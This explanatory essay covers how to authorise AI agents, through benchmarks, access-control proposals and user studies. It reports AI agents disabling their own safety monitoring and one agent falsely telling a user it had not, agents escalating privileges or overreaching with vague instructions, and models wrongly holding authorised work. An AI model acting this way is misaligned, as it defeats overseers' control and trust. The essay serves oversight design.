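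Several other benchmarks from 2026 score a particular choice. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) scores whether a model proceeds with a proposed action at work or holds it for review. Across 30 configurations, models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed only 1.0% of the unsafe ones. If authorised and unsafe actions were equally common, the two kinds of error would do the same total harm when an unsafe action was about 28 times as bad as a needless delay. Many of the authorised actions were designed to look dangerous, so ordinary work would probably trigger fewer needless delays. A secondary score gives up to four times as much weight to errors about actions that are hard to undo.

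Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found almost the opposite. They gave coding agents deliberately vague instructions, such as to delete "the old one" when several things fitted. They compared the system before and after to see whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or gone further than it should. Agents did at least one of these in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible.

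The results differ partly because Serdar and Mertayak supplied all the relevant evidence, while Ji and colleagues withheld some of it. The form of the test also matters, since models in the first benchmark judged an action someone else had proposed, while agents in the second had a job to finish.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared the two forms directly. Its scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether an agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. Models could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action in the same scenario. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two tests differed in several ways, including whether permission was mentioned, so the cause is unclear.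 Still, a company that tested only the model's judgement could fall into the framing trap and badly overestimate how often its agent would ask.

*SEAM* (2026) suggests that the timing of information matters too. Its agents sometimes had to combine facts from several web pages to see that confirming a request would harm someone. When asked whether to proceed, they said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the crucial fact was on the site record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it earlier in an email. A test that puts all the facts on one screen would miss this weakness. *JarvisBench* (2026) tests timing with tasks in which a decision that belongs to the user becomes clear only after the agent has started work.

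A model can score well overall without responding to what matters. Pochampally's simple rule, which looked for certain words and phrases, agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. The only human judges were three students, and some pairs differed in more than the intended feature, so the benchmark is better at exposing this problem than at ranking models.

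Pochampally therefore recommends reporting separately how well a model agrees with people, whether it responds to relevant changes, how much the wording of the question affects it, what it does when it has to act, and whether its action matches the intended one. When the test included a written policy on when to ask, the three models Pochampally tested followed it in at least 97% of cases. So an organisation that wants an agent to ask before every permanent deletion should write that rule down, then test the agent on real tasks in which deleting a file would be the quickest way to finish.

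## What if the decisions cannot be listed in advance?

A company can require an agent to ask before every permanent deletion only if someone has thought of deletion beforehand. Suppose an online shop tells an agent to cut its data storage bill and leaves it to work overnight. The agent might delete a set of backups it considers redundant, shrink customers' photographs, move records to a cheaper data centre abroad, or sign a three-year contract to get a discount. The manager who made the request may not have thought of any of these, so a list of delegated decisions written that afternoon would leave them out. The manager could add them the next morning, but the backups would already have been deleted.

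This is a serious objection to describing systems by their decisions, and people who design permissions for agents largely accept that the decisions cannot all be listed in advance. Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone delegates a task to it. The agent may discover a file or switch to another tool only after it has seen some results. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats listing every operation that an agent may perform as infeasible. A rating of overall autonomy avoids this difficulty, because people don't need to know what an agent will do to see that it runs all night unsupervised.

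### Agents that interpret their own permissions

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine internal engineering work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One was told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and treated this as a reason to suppress security alerts. The other removed a monitor to make its code match an example, then told the user that it had not done so.

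A longer list of decisions would probably not have helped. Whether to switch off monitoring is an obvious item for such a list, and *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another agent had already told the second one never to switch it off. The agents went wrong earlier, when they decided what their instructions permitted. The first agent initially concluded that the ban on messages did not cover security alerts, then changed its mind.

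OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Clearer instructions would help an agent that misreads them, but not one that tends to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases, but these reports do not establish how often this happens.

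Zhou and Zhang distinguish between resolving a choice within a permission and expanding the permission. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm. If the agent looks in a trusted directory and finds that the contact is Alice, it has resolved a choice. If the agent reads a document that contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following that instruction would expand the permission, which requires approval from someone with the authority to expand it.

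OpenAI's agents expanded their permissions but treated this as interpreting the permissions they had. The distinction between interpreting and expanding permissions therefore protects people only if a person or system other than the agent applies it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does this. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the classifier caught Claude choosing a role with full administrative control.

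### A thousand small choices

Suppose that the shop's agent makes 1,000 choices overnight and that each has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. A manager might reasonably accept any one of them. If the choices are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is:

**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

To keep the overall chance of harm to 5%, the chance from each choice would have to be about one in 19,500. An inventory that rated every choice separately could label all 1,000 "low risk" even if the night's work as a whole was dangerous.

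But the choices are unlikely to be independent. At one extreme, they might all rest on a single assumption, such as which backups are redundant, that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of any harm is then only 0.1%, but if the assumption is wrong, all 1,000 choices are harmful. The average is still one harmful choice per night, the same as if the choices were independent. The shop can probably recover from one bad choice more easily than from 1,000, so it needs to know which choices depend on each other as well as how risky each one is.

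One choice can also make the next more dangerous. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorisation. When it ran into technical failures, it tried operations that required greater privileges instead of reconsidering. It finally tried to install something as an administrator, but the computer's permission settings blocked the attempt. Estimating each command's risk in isolation would have missed this pattern.

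### When one agent instructs another

When an agent hands part of its job to another agent, it also passes on its instructions, often in its own words. In the second OpenAI case, the agent loosened the requirement for monitoring to "as appropriate" when it handed over the work, and both agents took this as permission to drop the monitor. The risk of losing a restriction grows with each handover. A restriction with a 95% chance of surviving each handover has only about a 77% chance of surviving five.

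Restrictions can also get lost when one program translates them for another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues the agent a general permission to send email. Because that permission is valid, the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob.

In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two other agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A list of what each agent may do would not reveal this problem, because the user's limit applies to the whole task. They suggest a shared record in which an agent must reserve the purchase before making it. The record would also need to cover orders whose outcome is unknown, since an agent that tries again after a timeout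 may be repeating an order that went through.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that permissions only shrink as they pass down a chain of agents. Each permission would state what the agent may do, up to what value, until when, and whether it may delegate the task further. Every handover would also preserve a record of who started the chain. The paper calls for research on how to represent decisions that an agent may not delegate.

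### Naming effects instead of actions

The most practical reply to the objection is that people can name the effects they care about without predicting the actions that might produce them. The shop could set rules for four classes of decision:

| Class of decision | What the agent might do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Delete the only copy of a backup | Stop and ask |
| Outside the workspace | Send customers' photographs to an outside compression service | Use approved services only |
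| Spending | Sign a three-year storage contract | Stop and ask above €100 in total |
| Access | Give itself or another agent rights to more files | Never |

The spending rule covers the three-year contract even if nobody foresaw it. Because the €100 limit applies to the total, the agent cannot avoid it by making many small purchases or by splitting them among other agents. All four rules are advance limits, and two of them create an approval gate at particular points in the run. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may remain workable when agents act too fast, or on too large a scale, for people to review what they do.

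If the harm is concentrated in a few decisions, having the agent stop at those for the manager to review can greatly reduce the accumulated risk. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, eight of the shop agent's 1,000 choices would be irreversible. If those eight accounted for 90% of the expected harm and the manager caught every mistake among them, the chance of serious harm overnight would fall to about 10%.

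Claude Code's auto mode already uses classes like these. Under the default rules quoted by Willison, an agent exceeds its scope if it goes into other projects or the user's home folder, and The Decoder lists live deployments among the actions blocked by default. An action's class can depend on circumstances. Code that is routinely uploaded to a team's private repository may be leaked if it is uploaded to a public one, so the classifier checks the destination first.

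*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests finding the decision that turns proposed work into an effect on the outside world, such as deploying code, changing data or contacting a customer, and naming the person who owns it. An agent might reach a deployment by thousands of routes, but they all pass through that decision. People can therefore identify and control it even if they cannot predict the steps before it.

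Zhou and Zhang also propose *staged authorisation*, in which the agent first gets permission only to explore. The shop's agent could read the list of files and compare storage prices, then present a plan before changing anything. By then it would know about the duplicate backups and the three-year discount, so the plan could list those decisions for the manager to approve or reject individually. Some decisions will still emerge later, and exploring can require access to sensitive files.

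Rules about effects work best for what an agent does directly, and some harmful decisions fit none of the shop's four classes. For example, an agent researching a question overnight could leave out inconvenient evidence. It would delete nothing, spend nothing and stay within its workspace, but its report could lead a manager to close the wrong warehouse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system without the right to make a decision may influence the person who has it.

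A general rule can also be too vague to apply reliably. OpenAI already expected its automated reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, a broad class that included the problem in the October cases. After those cases, OpenAI still had to give the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

### Do such rules protect people?

The most direct test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had discouraging results. In it, 113 people without a software background each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge or reading private messages.

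One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. In the third, people set a rule beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review, then approval | Rules set in advance |
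|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

People with advance rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they seldom used the rules to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve each action. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rules group.

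The result is therefore better evidence about approval gates than about classes of decision. The 16 "never" rules automatically blocked 31 unrequested actions, while the ten "allow" rules let 15 through. An "ask" rule correctly identifies the decision, but the outcome still depends on how the person responds.

Unrequested actions are also not always harmful. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and everyone in the rules group who was asked about it approved. The sessions took about 11 minutes, and nobody had real money or messages at stake. Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random. The difference between the rules group and the automated-review group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The study is good evidence that ordinary users do not automatically become safer by writing such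 rules, but a company's security team might write stricter ones.

In the main experiment, Yan sorted the actions into classes by hand. A real system has to recognise the class itself, and Yan separately tested how well a language model could classify 120 tools that an agent might call. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden class and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave five of them different action labels from one attempt to another. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

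Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with an *effect contract*, a statement of what it can access, what it can change, and where it can send data. The classifier would then have to infer less about what the tool does. But somebody has to keep the contract up to date. A compression tool might start forwarding photographs to an outside company, for example, without any change to its name or settings.

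Rules about an action's effects can be applied without overwhelming people with questions. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) reports on a business system that raised an action's risk level when, for example, the action affected another brand's records. Over four weeks, the system unnecessarily escalated 23 of 1,247 operations that changed data, or 1.8%. This rate measures false alarms but not how much harm the rules prevented.

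### Separating permission from capability

Several recent proposals separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the oil company ExxonMobil, gives each system one level from 1 to 5 for its capability and another for its permitted autonomy. Managers choose the permitted level after considering the risks, and it cannot exceed the capability level.

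They apply the scheme to two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It has a capability level of 4 but operates at level 3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly run repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret oil-field reports. It has a capability level of 3 but may only give advice, at level 2, partly because nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

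In both cases, the managers had to identify a consequential decision before they could choose a level. They based the level on the repair job or the equipment, and it serves as a convenient label for the result. Zheng and colleagues also rate each group of cooperating agents as a single system, because the group can carry out plans that no member could carry out alone. The two examples show that the scheme is usable, but the paper does not measure whether it reduced errors or accidents.

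*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that permissions should also change with circumstances. For example, a company might test a trading agent in calm markets and then allow it to trade alone. If prices start to swing wildly, those tests no longer justify the permission, even though the agent has not changed. The authorization system could then lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval. It would also recheck orders already waiting, so that the agent could not act on an outdated permission.

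Shajari tested this with controlled scenarios in one simulated trading system. The tests show that the software can withdraw permissions and reject outdated orders, but Shajari does not claim that it would prevent harm in other fields. The software can narrow a permission in time only if someone has already specified which market changes matter, so part of the original difficulty remains.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer only a choice between constant permission requests and AI safeguards that users could not always control. Few of the systems in the literature let users change or withdraw a permission they had already given. This is a significant gap for overnight work, because the manager may learn at midnight that a rule set in the afternoon was wrong.

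### What the length of a run adds

An overall measure of autonomy is useful because it does not require anyone to predict the agent's decisions. One such measure is how long the agent has worked without human contact, which is easy to record. It is reasonable to treat a long run as a warning sign because small risks have more opportunities to accumulate and the agent may lose track of its instructions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and trained a later model to do better.

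People also seem to be less involved in the work that is hardest to follow. In data from Anthropic, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. These shares are a model's estimates, and they are probably too high because the model tended to mark human involvement where there was none.

However, an agent may run for longer because it needs less correction. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Run length is therefore more useful for deciding when to check on an agent than for measuring how much harm it is doing.

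The two descriptions can be combined, since each covers a weakness of the other. A time limit applies to every decision, including those nobody foresaw, but treats them all alike. Rules about effects single out the serious decisions but can miss effects that build up gradually. OpenAI uses a monitor that examines a run as a whole and can pause it. But OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

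For the shop's agent, a combined description might read: "The agent works for up to two hours without contact. It asks before deleting an only copy or spending more than €100 in total. It cannot send customer data to unapproved services or grant new access." This is much shorter than a list of every possible choice and more informative than a level from 1 to 5. The manager cannot learn from it which backups the agent will consider redundant, but will get a chance to object before the agent deletes what it recognises as the only copy. If the agent mistakes that copy for a duplicate, the rule will not make it ask.
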